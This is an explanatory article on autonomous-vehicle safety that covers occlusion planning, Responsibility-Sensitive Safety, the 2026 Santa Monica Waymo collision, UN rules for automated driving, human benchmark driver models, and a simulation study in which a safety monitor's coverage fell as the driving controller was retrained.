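A parked van is worse than an amber light because the car cannot detect whether there is any danger at all. Fraichard and Asama applied their idea to this problem from the start, by planning motions that would always leave the robot a way to avoid an unexpected obstacle. Fraichard returned to the problem with Sara Bouraine in a talk on robots with a limited field of view among moving obstacles, given at the Robotics: Science and Systems workshop *Guaranteeing Motion Safety for Robots* (2011). Their published work on the subject offers a weaker guarantee, which they call passive motion safety, that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. They could not guarantee more because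 no robot can prevent somebody from running into it.

To give even this guarantee, a car has to slow down before it detects anyone. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which respond once the car has detected or inferred a hazard, from proactive ones, which keep a safe manoeuvre available while the hazard is still uncertain. Most safety monitors are reactive. A proactive planner approaching the van would make two plans, one for the road staying clear and one for somebody stepping out. Both plans begin with the same stretch of driving, and the car commits only to that stretch. By the end of it, the car has to be moving slowly enough to stop if somebody appears.

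In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics, the van shrinks the set of safe states although nothing about the car has changed. They also require the planner to keep both continuations open for as long as both remain possible, even if one is unlikely. Estimated probabilities can still influence how much weight each one gets. The opposite danger is that the car drives so cautiously that it hardly moves. How cautiously it has to drive depends on what the planner may assume about the people it cannot detect.

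### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such assumptions in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They start from the premise that no car can be absolutely safe on a public road. On a crowded motorway, a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore has the more modest aim that the car should never cause an accident.

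The best-known part is a formula for the minimum distance to the car in front:

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v*𝒻 the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case at each step. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. Meanwhile the front car brakes at up to *B*, and the last term is the distance it covers before it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

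If two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car may travel 12.8 metres before it brakes and 67.6 metres while braking. The front car needs 39.1 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 41.3 metres.

RSS requires the car to assume that a person may emerge from out of sight, but no faster than a reasonable speed that the designers or regulators set beforehand. From the moment the person becomes visible, the car must make the proper response. If the person was moving faster than the assumed limit, the car is not responsible for the collision.

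A simplified calculation shows what a rule of this kind demands. Suppose a car drives past a van, with a sideways gap *g* between the van and the car's path, and nobody runs out faster than *w*. A person then needs at least *g*/*w* seconds to reach the path. Either the front of the car passes the spot within that time or the car must be able to stop short of it. One of the two is always possible if the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in *g*/*w* seconds, which gives a speed limit:

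*v* ≤ 2*a*(*g*/*w* − *t*)

where *a* is the braking rate again. With a gap of 2 metres, a running speed of 2.5 metres per second and the earlier values of 7 m/s² and half a second, the limit is 15 km/h. If the car moves over by a metre, the limit rises to 35 km/h. Cutting the delay to 0.2 seconds instead raises it to 30 km/h. But a child who sprints out at 4 metres per second crosses the 2-metre gap in half a second, the same as the original delay, and the limit drops to zero. The guarantee is very sensitive to the assumed running speed, and no amount of mathematics can say what that speed should be.

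Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on the road follows the rules, there will be no collisions. They show that if all distances are safe now, and every car makes its prescribed response as soon as a distance becomes unsafe, nobody collides in the next moment, and the same argument then applies to each moment after that. The proof assumes that the cars perceive each other correctly, and the paper deals with sensing errors separately.

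Real traffic breaks the assumptions in several ways. For example, another car can cut in and leave too short a gap. If it pulls in 10 metres ahead at 90 km/h and immediately brakes as hard as it can, the rear car travels 12.5 metres during its half-second response time, so they collide even if their brakes are equally good. RSS forbids such a cut-in and assigns responsibility to the driver who cut in. It also requires the rear car to restore a safe distance afterwards, and to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the collision still counts towards *d* in the accident-floor calculation, whoever caused it.

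The formula needs a value for *b*, the braking the rear car can rely on, but the car does not know exactly how slippery the road is. If *b* is really 3 m/s² instead of 5 and the front car can still brake at 8, perhaps because it has better tyres, the required gap grows from 41 to 86 metres. If the whole road is slippery and both cars can manage only 3 m/s², 21 metres is enough, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The required gap between two cars depends mostly on the difference in their braking. A pedestrian has no braking distance to subtract, so nothing offsets the loss of grip. To stop within 12 metres at half the earlier braking rate, the car would have to be travelling at about 27 km/h instead of 36. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the values can be set differently for wet roads, ice and snow, but this works only as well as the car can estimate the grip before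 it has to brake.

The formula also assumes a limit on how sharply the front car can slow down, but a car that hits a wall stops much faster than any brakes allow. Designers could instead assume that the car in front may stop dead, but the required gap in the example would then almost double, to 80 metres. Other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that large, and each one would make it too short again. RSS deliberately accepts some unlikely dangers so that cars can still get anywhere, which is reasonable. However, the proof can't establish how often those dangers occur, and children who run into the road can't be expected to follow any rules.

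### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events from video taken by the car and by a school surveillance camera. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around the front of it and crossed quickly behind the vehicle ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. This large SUV stood between her and the approaching Waymo car.

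The car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. Fire department responders examined her and let her go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

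Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the event as evidence that its system works. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. The Robot Report said the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

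If Waymo's figures are right, braking to 6 mph left the car with only about an eighth of its original energy, whereas at 14 mph it would have had two thirds. With braking at 7 m/s² in both cases, a human would hit at 14 mph by starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the car did. That delay is plausible for a person compared with a computer. But the comparison covers only how quickly a driver reacts in a given situation, not whether a careful driver would have passed a queue outside a school at 17 mph.

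Based on the same figures, a car at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked just as hard. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and a car at 15 mph starts with only 15² = 225. The result holds whatever the braking rate was, and even if the true impact speed was as high as 8 mph. The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the site, but according to the NTSB, a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

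The collision was also close to the limit of what a monitor could have prevented at 17 mph. A car doing 6 mph and braking at 7 m/s² stops in another half metre, a distance it covers in 0.07 seconds at 17 mph. At that rate, the car would have stopped in time if the brakes had taken hold 0.07 seconds sooner. The girl had also nearly made it across, since she came from the car's left and the impact was at its front right. Waymo has not published the braking rate or the length of the delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether any monitor with the same hardware could have braked that much sooner, but the controller could certainly have driven at the lower speed.

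The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating that earlier choice. It opened its inquiry on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is looking at whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It also expects to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and near school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. It later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and recognise children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers.

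The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March 2026 listed all aspects of the crash as still under investigation. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the NHTSA inquiry but gave no outcome. It mainly covered a separate inquiry into whether a software update had stopped 2,895 Waymo vehicles from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update, though the company reports no citations since March. The flashing lights on a bus, unlike a girl behind an SUV, are visible before any child steps out, so the controller has time to stop.

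## How vehicle regulations separate preventable from unpreventable crashes

Some vehicle laws only require an automated car to avoid crashes that a competent driver could have prevented, so regulators have to decide which crashes those are. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical criteria for this. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's help on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation.

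The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle, and it must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and shortened the gap. When driving at up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. The regulation allows for some failures in other conditions, which would include a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but even then the system must not switch itself off.

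### When another car cuts in

The regulation goes into most detail about a slower car that moves into the lane just ahead. It measures the danger by the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The measurement applies at the moment when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if

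time to collision > *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the earlier stopping-distance formula with the closing speed in place of the car's own speed, divided through by *v*. It assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

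An annex adds a simulated "competent and careful" human driver, who can brake but not steer. This driver notices the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the cut-in counts as preventable.

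Suppose an automated car travels at 108 km/h and another car cuts in at 72 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The formula gives a threshold of 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the other car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and its tyres start 0.8 metres from the lane marking, the simulated human begins to brake about 0.4 seconds after the measuring point and needs a gap of 13.7 metres.

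| Gap at the measuring point | Time to collision | Machine assumed in the formula | Simulated human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.5 s | avoids it with 3.2 m to spare | avoids it with 1.3 m to spare |
| 13 m | 1.3 s | avoids it with 1.2 m to spare | hits at a closing speed of 12 km/h |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | hits at a closing speed of 17 km/h | hits at a closing speed of 27 km/h |

Both tests class the 15-metre cut-in as preventable and the 10-metre one as unpreventable, but at 13 metres only the formula classes the collision as preventable. The automated car has to avoid that collision because the formula is a requirement, while the simulated driver is only guidance. According to the annex, machines are expected to be able to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

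A car that brakes at 8 m/s² could avoid even the 10-metre collision, because with the same delay it needs only 9.8 metres. A driver who reacted to the other car's first sideways movement could avoid it by braking at 6 m/s², even with the full 0.75-second delay, because they would already be braking before the measuring point. The collision is "unpreventable" only for a particular delay, braking strength and moment of noticing.

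The rule also leaves out very sudden swerves. If the other car moves sideways at 1.8 metres per second, it covers the 1.1 metres to the measuring point in 0.61 seconds. That is less than the required 0.72 seconds of visible movement, so the formula imposes no requirement, however large the gap.

### Four driver models and the same 99 cut-ins

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how much the classification of crashes as preventable or unpreventable depends on the driver model. They compared the regulation's formula and its simulated human with a simulated driver who follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and with their own "fuzzy" model. The fuzzy model rates danger from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, starting gently well before an emergency.

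The researchers took 99 severe cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways. The human drivers avoided a collision in every one, so a good model should class all 99 as preventable. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that drove in adjacent lanes without crossing the lane marking, where braking was unnecessary.

| Model | Cut-ins classed as unpreventable, out of 99 | Pairs in which the model braked although nobody cut in |
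|---|---|---|
| Formula in the regulation | 14 | 0 |
| Simulated competent human | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the first two models classed as unpreventable, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s², less than half the braking the simulated human is capable of. They had seen the cut-in coming and eased off early. The two models respond only after the other car has clearly left its place in the lane, when even hard braking is too late. These cut-ins give a usable warning to a driver who anticipates, even though they look like direct transitions to one who only reacts to emergencies.

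Anticipating cut-ins also leads to unnecessary braking, as the last column shows. The fuzzy model braked in about 6% of the pairs where nobody cut in, and each of these would count as a false alarm in the accident-rate formula. These false alarms were mostly mild, and Mattas and colleagues found that the model's braking pattern was close to that of real drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety braked far less often but much harder, which could surprise the traffic behind. In some simulated cut-ins, its braking caused a collision that the car would have avoided by keeping a steady speed.

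Anticipation did not help when the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle. All three models tested on this scenario had some collisions at motorway speeds, because the obstacle was hidden until the car ahead moved away. Each model kept its usual following distance, however, and a longer one would have left more room to stop.

The recordings contain no crashes, so they can show that a model is too lenient towards machines but cannot show where real drivers would fail. Mattas and colleagues were also judging their own proposal against its rivals. The UN has since added the fuzzy model to the regulation as a second reference driver, so the annex now contains two models that can give different answers on whether a crash in the same cut-in was preventable.

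Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) then tested both models on more dangerous events in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving, removed the real driver's braking from each, and let the models respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

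The simulated competent human braked in 34 of the 38 events, later than the real driver in 27 of them, and crashed in three. In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. This fits the model's design, which keeps reaction time the same however urgent the situation is. The fuzzy model had no crashes and braked earlier than the real driver in 28 events. In five it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car still two lanes away.

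Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent enough and the second is probably too careful. The comparison somewhat favours the real drivers, because the sample contained only events in which they avoided a crash. But crashes made up fewer than 0.5% of the cut-in events the researchers sampled from. The drivers were also not an especially skilled group, as two thirds of them were under 35. A regulator who used the first model could therefore excuse a machine for crashes that ordinary young drivers avoid.

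### The British standard and the new UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety in Great Britain overall. According to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

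The government published its draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) lists the principles' five themes, which include anticipating hazards, adapting to road conditions, reacting, and obeying traffic rules. A car that reacts instantly but passes a line of parked vans too fast could therefore fail to meet the principles. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

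The UN has also moved beyond lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two texts because two international agreements govern vehicle rules. One is a UN Regulation, listed as No. 185 by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Under the treaty procedure described in a notice from the United Nations (2026), it takes effect for every party that has not objected or opted out. The other is a global technical regulation, a kind that takes effect through each country's own rule-making, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

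The new rules rely on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case and the company's system for managing safety as the core of the framework. A formula for cut-ins suits a motorway, but nobody could write one for every situation on a city street. However, a safety case is harder to check than a formula. Mattas and colleagues raised the same problem with overall safety targets in 2022, noting that they suit policymakers but that manufacturers struggle to prove they have met them. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but as a beginning rather than final proof that the technology is safe.

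### How large is the unpreventable share?

An early estimate came from six Waymo researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. They reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017, then simulated each crash again with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. They ran two-vehicle crashes once for each role, which gave 91 simulations.

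In 52 of these simulations, the software took the place of the road user whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided every collision, mostly because it does not do things like run red lights or drive drunk. The other 39 simulations are more informative about unpreventable crashes, because the software had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided the collision in 82% of them and made it less severe in another 10%. In the remaining three simulations (8%), the outcome hardly changed, and each time another vehicle hit the car from behind.

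A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo released in 2022 and the engineering society SAE published in 2026, compared Waymo's software with a good human driver. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues modelled a sober driver who is always watching the danger, though they note that no such driver exists. The model's reaction time depends on the situation, unlike the fixed delays in the UN regulation. The team left out the rear-end cases and kept the 16 simulations in which the Waymo car had needed an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. The attentive driver prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

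Six of the 16 emergencies were unpreventable by the human standard, and four by the standard of Waymo's software. Together, the two studies suggest that this difference matters less than the software's ordinary driving. The software avoided 32 of the 39 collisions that somebody else had started, and it needed an emergency manoeuvre in only 12 of those 32. In the other 20, its ordinary driving had kept it out of the emergency.

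The model of an attentive driver starts at the speed and position that the Waymo car had already chosen, so the comparison tests only reactions, not earlier decisions. Waymo's claim about an attentive human in the Santa Monica collision has the same limit.

The Chandler figures also depend on police reports, and each simulation produced a single outcome without allowing for errors in the reconstruction or variation in the software's behaviour. Scanlon and colleagues warn against reading the results as a full estimate of safety. Every case began as a crash between human road users, so the sample cannot include crashes that only an automated car would have. Sixteen emergencies are too few to give a reliable percentage for any other city.

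Crash rates from real driving avoid some of these problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study in which Kusano and other Waymo staff compared the company's driverless cars with human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. For the driverless cars, crashes with a reported injury were 80% less frequent and crashes reported to the police 55% less frequent. A second study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

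Insurance records give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles by Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with newer cars with driver-assistance systems.

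None of these studies sorts the remaining crashes into preventable and unpreventable ones, but the overall crash rate puts an upper limit on the accident floor because it includes both kinds. If the 80% figure is right, Waymo's rate of injury crashes that no monitor could have prevented is at most a fifth of the human injury crash rate. The true floor could be far lower. This limit applies only to the roads and speeds at which these cars operated.

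The insurance figures are less useful for estimating the floor of unpreventable crashes because they count liability claims, which other people bring when they hold the car responsible. If someone rear-ends a Waymo car waiting at a red light, the claim normally goes to the other driver's insurer. The figures therefore usually leave out the kind of crash that Waymo's software could not prevent in the Chandler simulations.

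*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, from October 2026, compares the types of crashes that occurred during driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers. This avoids estimating how many miles humans drive under similar conditions, but it cannot show whether automated cars crash less often. Its results agree with the crash-rate studies about which types have become rarer. When intersection crashes fall faster than the total, other types make up a larger share of the remaining crashes, even if their own rates have not risen.

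Fatal crashes are still too rare to provide this kind of evidence. Scanlon and colleagues cited estimates that comparing them would require more than 10 billion miles of driving. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026, about 2% of that distance.

### Which driver should set the standard?

One side of the debate holds that it is fair to judge automated cars against a competent human driver. Society already accepts this standard for people, and a car that meets it exposes nobody to more risk than a careful driver would. An authority can also simulate such a driver before it approves a car. If the standard were the best possible machine, every improvement by one manufacturer would turn some of its competitors' unpreventable crashes into preventable ones, and no company could know in advance what it had to achieve. Olleja and colleagues warn that an overly cautious reference driver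 has a similar effect, because crashes that no careful human could have avoided would count as preventable.

The other side argues that a machine should be held responsible for any crash that a faster or more cautious machine would have avoided. The simulated human takes 1.15 seconds to judge the risk and move a foot to the brake, which is a human limitation. If the car's own brakes could have prevented the crash in the 13-metre cut-in, knowing that a human would have crashed too does not help the victim. The same argument applies to earlier choices, such as how fast to approach a queue of cars outside a school. Mattas and colleagues support this part of the argument. They say last-moment reactions are a suitable test for a driver-assistance system, but a fully self-driving car should also avoid getting into emergencies.

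Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge single crashes or totals. Slides from 2020 by Ciuffo, one of Mattas's co-authors, show that early UN drafts included two standards, that automated cars should cause no foreseeable and preventable accidents and that they should perform at least as safely as human drivers overall. A fleet can meet either standard and fail the other. It might have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still hit someone any careful driver would have avoided. Or it might match a competent human in every simulated cut-in but follow other cars so closely that it faces far more emergencies. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the European rules do not specify whether to judge single crashes or totals, since a comparison with a competent driver could use accident statistics, traffic violations or changes in traffic flow.

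The simulated human driver works reasonably well as a minimum standard for approving a car, but it is a poor guide to whether a monitor could have prevented a particular crash, because that depends on the car's own sensors, delay and brakes. An investigator who relied on it would attribute the 13-metre collision to the accident floor, and the manufacturer would have no reason to look for the fault. The lane-keeping regulation already avoids this mistake in its cut-in formula, where the 0.35 seconds and 6 m/s² describe a machine. Regulators can tighten both numbers as machines improve. They would find it much harder to specify how early a car should slow for a neighbour that might change lanes, since a more cautious car would also brake more for drivers who were only drifting within their own lane.

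## A simulated car whose monitor became less effective as its driver improved

Companies that build automated cars keep retraining the neural networks that drive them, and every new version needs fresh evidence that it is safe. A safety monitor seems to offer a shortcut. Engineers test the controller alone to find out how often it would crash, test the monitor in simulation to find its coverage, and multiply:

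accident rate = crash rate without the monitor × (1 − coverage)

If the controller alone would crash once every 10,000 hours and the monitor prevents 99% of those crashes, the car should crash once every million hours. Measuring these two rates separately takes much less testing than waiting for accidents that rare. After an update, the engineers would only have to measure the controller's crash rate again.

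Terrosi and colleagues call this shortcut "illusory". The multiplication is correct if both numbers were measured with the same controller, but coverage measured with one controller may be wrong for the next.

### Why coverage depends on the controller

*Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) explains the problem for programs that pair a main component with a checker, which inspects each result and raises an alarm when it detects a wrong one. In the paper's example, a program calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2. The checker flags any result greater than 1 or greater than the number itself, allowing for a small numerical error, so it misses results that are too low. Its coverage is therefore 100% for a program whose wrong answers are all above 1, but zero for a program whose wrong answers are all too low.

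The same thing can happen in a car. Suppose a car meets a stationary vehicle 1,000 times and a cyclist crossing from the side 1,000 times. Its monitor prevents 95% of the crashes the controller would otherwise have with stationary vehicles, but only 20% of those with cyclists.

| Controller | Crashes with vehicles, no monitor | Crashes with cyclists, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes left with the monitor |
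|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| After training that fixes only crashes with vehicles | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| After training that also adds a crash with a cyclist | 2 | 2 | 0.575 | 1.7 |

A car can become safer even as coverage drops, as in the middle row, where the controller now avoids crashes that the monitor used to prevent. In the last row, the controller alone would crash 60% less often than before training, but the car with its monitor crashes more often. Engineers who reused the old coverage would have predicted 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 crashes instead of 1.7.

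Popov and Strigini express the general relationship with a correction term. Let *f* be the probability that the controller fails in a particular situation, and *k* the monitor's coverage in that situation. If *F* and *K* are the averages of *f* and *k* over all the situations the car meets, then

accident probability = *F*(1 − *K*) − cov(*f*, *k*)

The covariance, cov(*f*, *k*), is positive if the controller fails mostly where the monitor works well, and negative if the controller fails mostly where the monitor works badly. In the example, *K* is always 0.575. Before training, *F*(1 − *K*) is 4.25 crashes in the 2,000 situations, and the covariance lowers this by 3 because nine in ten failures involve stationary vehicles. In the last row, the controller fails equally often in both situations, so the covariance is zero. Engineers do not know the sign of the covariance in advance, so they cannot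 assume that leaving it out is cautious.

The shortcut does work if a change makes failures more or less frequent without altering their mix. Popov and Strigini give the example of computer faults caused by cosmic rays. Testers can expose a computer to the same mix of radiation at a higher intensity, measure what fraction of the faults its checker catches, and apply the result to normal operation. Retraining a neural network can change which mistakes the controller makes, so the shortcut may not work there. An update is certain to help only if the new version still handles every situation the old one handled.

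Adding a monitor comes closer to meeting that condition than retraining a controller does. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, point out that a system with an extra independent monitor should fail only in some of the situations where it failed before, unless the design contains an error. They also examine how far an old version's record can support claims about a new one when engineers assume only that the new version is probably at least as safe. Under the most pessimistic beliefs that fit this assumption, a very long accident-free record for the old version eventually reduces confidence in the new one, because an exceptionally safe predecessor is harder to match.

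### Five versions of one driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether training a controller can reduce its monitor's coverage in practice. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Their controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data into driving commands. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. They saved the network at five stages of training.

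The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It had its own simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It compared two successive scans to track objects and estimate how fast the car was approaching those ahead. It triggered emergency braking if the car came too close to stop in time.

The researchers planned 150 trips, each from a different starting point through 15 other places in the simulated city. They ran every trip at four levels of difficulty. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. They ran each trip at each level with four variations of the random events, which gave 2,400 scenarios. All five versions of the controller drove every scenario.

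Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the researchers recorded its commands. They then replayed the run with the monitor active, but let it brake only in the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car, and the dangerous situation might never have arisen.

The researchers based the 2 seconds on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. At that speed, a car covers 27.8 metres in 2 seconds and needs 20.7 metres to stop, by the earlier dry-road calculation, which includes a half-second delay. The monitor could therefore stop the car in time for a stationary obstacle if it raised the alarm within about the first half second of those 2 seconds.

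### A better driver in a less safe car

At the default difficulty, the five versions performed as follows:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

The shortcut would have worked between stages 1 and 2. The controller improved, coverage stayed at 0.76, and crashes with the monitor fell by almost half. From stage 2 to stage 5, crashes without the monitor fell by another 42%, from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, but coverage dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, and the monitored car crashed slightly more often at stage 5 than at stage 2.

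At stage 3 the controller was worse than at stage 2 and coverage was also lower, so coverage did not fall only when the controller improved. This fits Popov and Strigini's argument that coverage depends on the mix of dangers rather than their number.

The largest setback came at the difficulty level with twice as many vehicles. Over 1,000 km, the stage 2 controller would have crashed 690 times without the monitor. The monitor's coverage was 0.75, so it prevented about 517 of these crashes and left 173. The stage 5 controller would have crashed only 510 times without the monitor, but coverage fell to 0.60, so the monitor prevented 306 crashes and left 204. Training reduced the number of crashes that would occur without the monitor by 180, but the monitor prevented 211 fewer, so the car with the better controller crashed 18% more often.

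If training had removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented, 173 would have remained. The rise to 204 means the stage 5 controller crashed more often per kilometre in ways this monitor did not stop. Coverage would have had to be at least 0.66 to keep the car as safe as it was at stage 2.

The stage 5 car also crashed more often than the stage 2 car at the other three levels, by 4% at the default and 14% at each of the other two. Averaged over all four levels, the rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An engineer who measured the stage 5 controller but reused the stage 2 coverage figure would have calculated 0.107, which is 39% too low. The engineer would have expected the update to cut crashes by 31%, but it increased them by 13%.

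The monitor still helped every version of the controller. The stage 5 car was also safer than the stage 1 car at every level, although the last three stages of training did not make it safer. Coverage alone cannot show the monitor's benefit or the car's improvement, because it is a share of a changing total. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes separate measures for the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the resulting loss in system performance. The remaining hazard matters most to other people on the road. In the doubled-traffic test, it was 173 crashes at stage 2 and 204 at stage 5.

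### How far the result can be trusted

Terrosi and colleagues offer their numbers as proof that such "unwelcome surprises" can occur, not as estimates for real cars. They conclude that nobody can base a safety argument on these surprises being rare.

The paper gives no margins of error. Each run ended at the first crash, so each version had at most 600 crashes per difficulty level. If the crashes were independent, an 18% difference in the crashes that remained could arise by chance about one time in ten, even with 600 crashes. The stage 5 car did worse at all four levels, so chance is a less likely explanation. The drop in coverage is much too large to be chance. But the better versions also drove further before crashing, so they reached parts of the trips that worse versions never reached.

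All five versions came from one course of training, and another might have produced a different pattern. The drop was smaller in preliminary results that Terrosi and colleagues presented in February 2021, in which the monitor prevented 82% of crashes at stage 2 and 74% at stage 5.

The researchers' accident category covers every crash that the monitor failed to prevent, including any that a better detection rule might have prevented. The accident floor for the stage 5 car in doubled traffic could therefore be anywhere between zero and 204 crashes per 1,000 km.

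The researchers could replay each crash with full braking from the start of the last 2 seconds, whether or not the monitor had raised an alarm. If the car still crashed, no monitor that could only brake during those 2 seconds would have prevented it. Any crashes that the braking did prevent would be due to late or missed detection.

The simulated car also drove very badly. At the default difficulty, the stage 5 controller would have crashed every 3.4 km without the monitor, and it still crashed every 8 km with it. This gave the researchers plenty of crashes to count, but a mature controller may fail in quite different ways. Its loss of coverage could be smaller or larger. It could be larger because long training tends to remove common dangers, which are probably the ones that engineers designed the monitor to catch.

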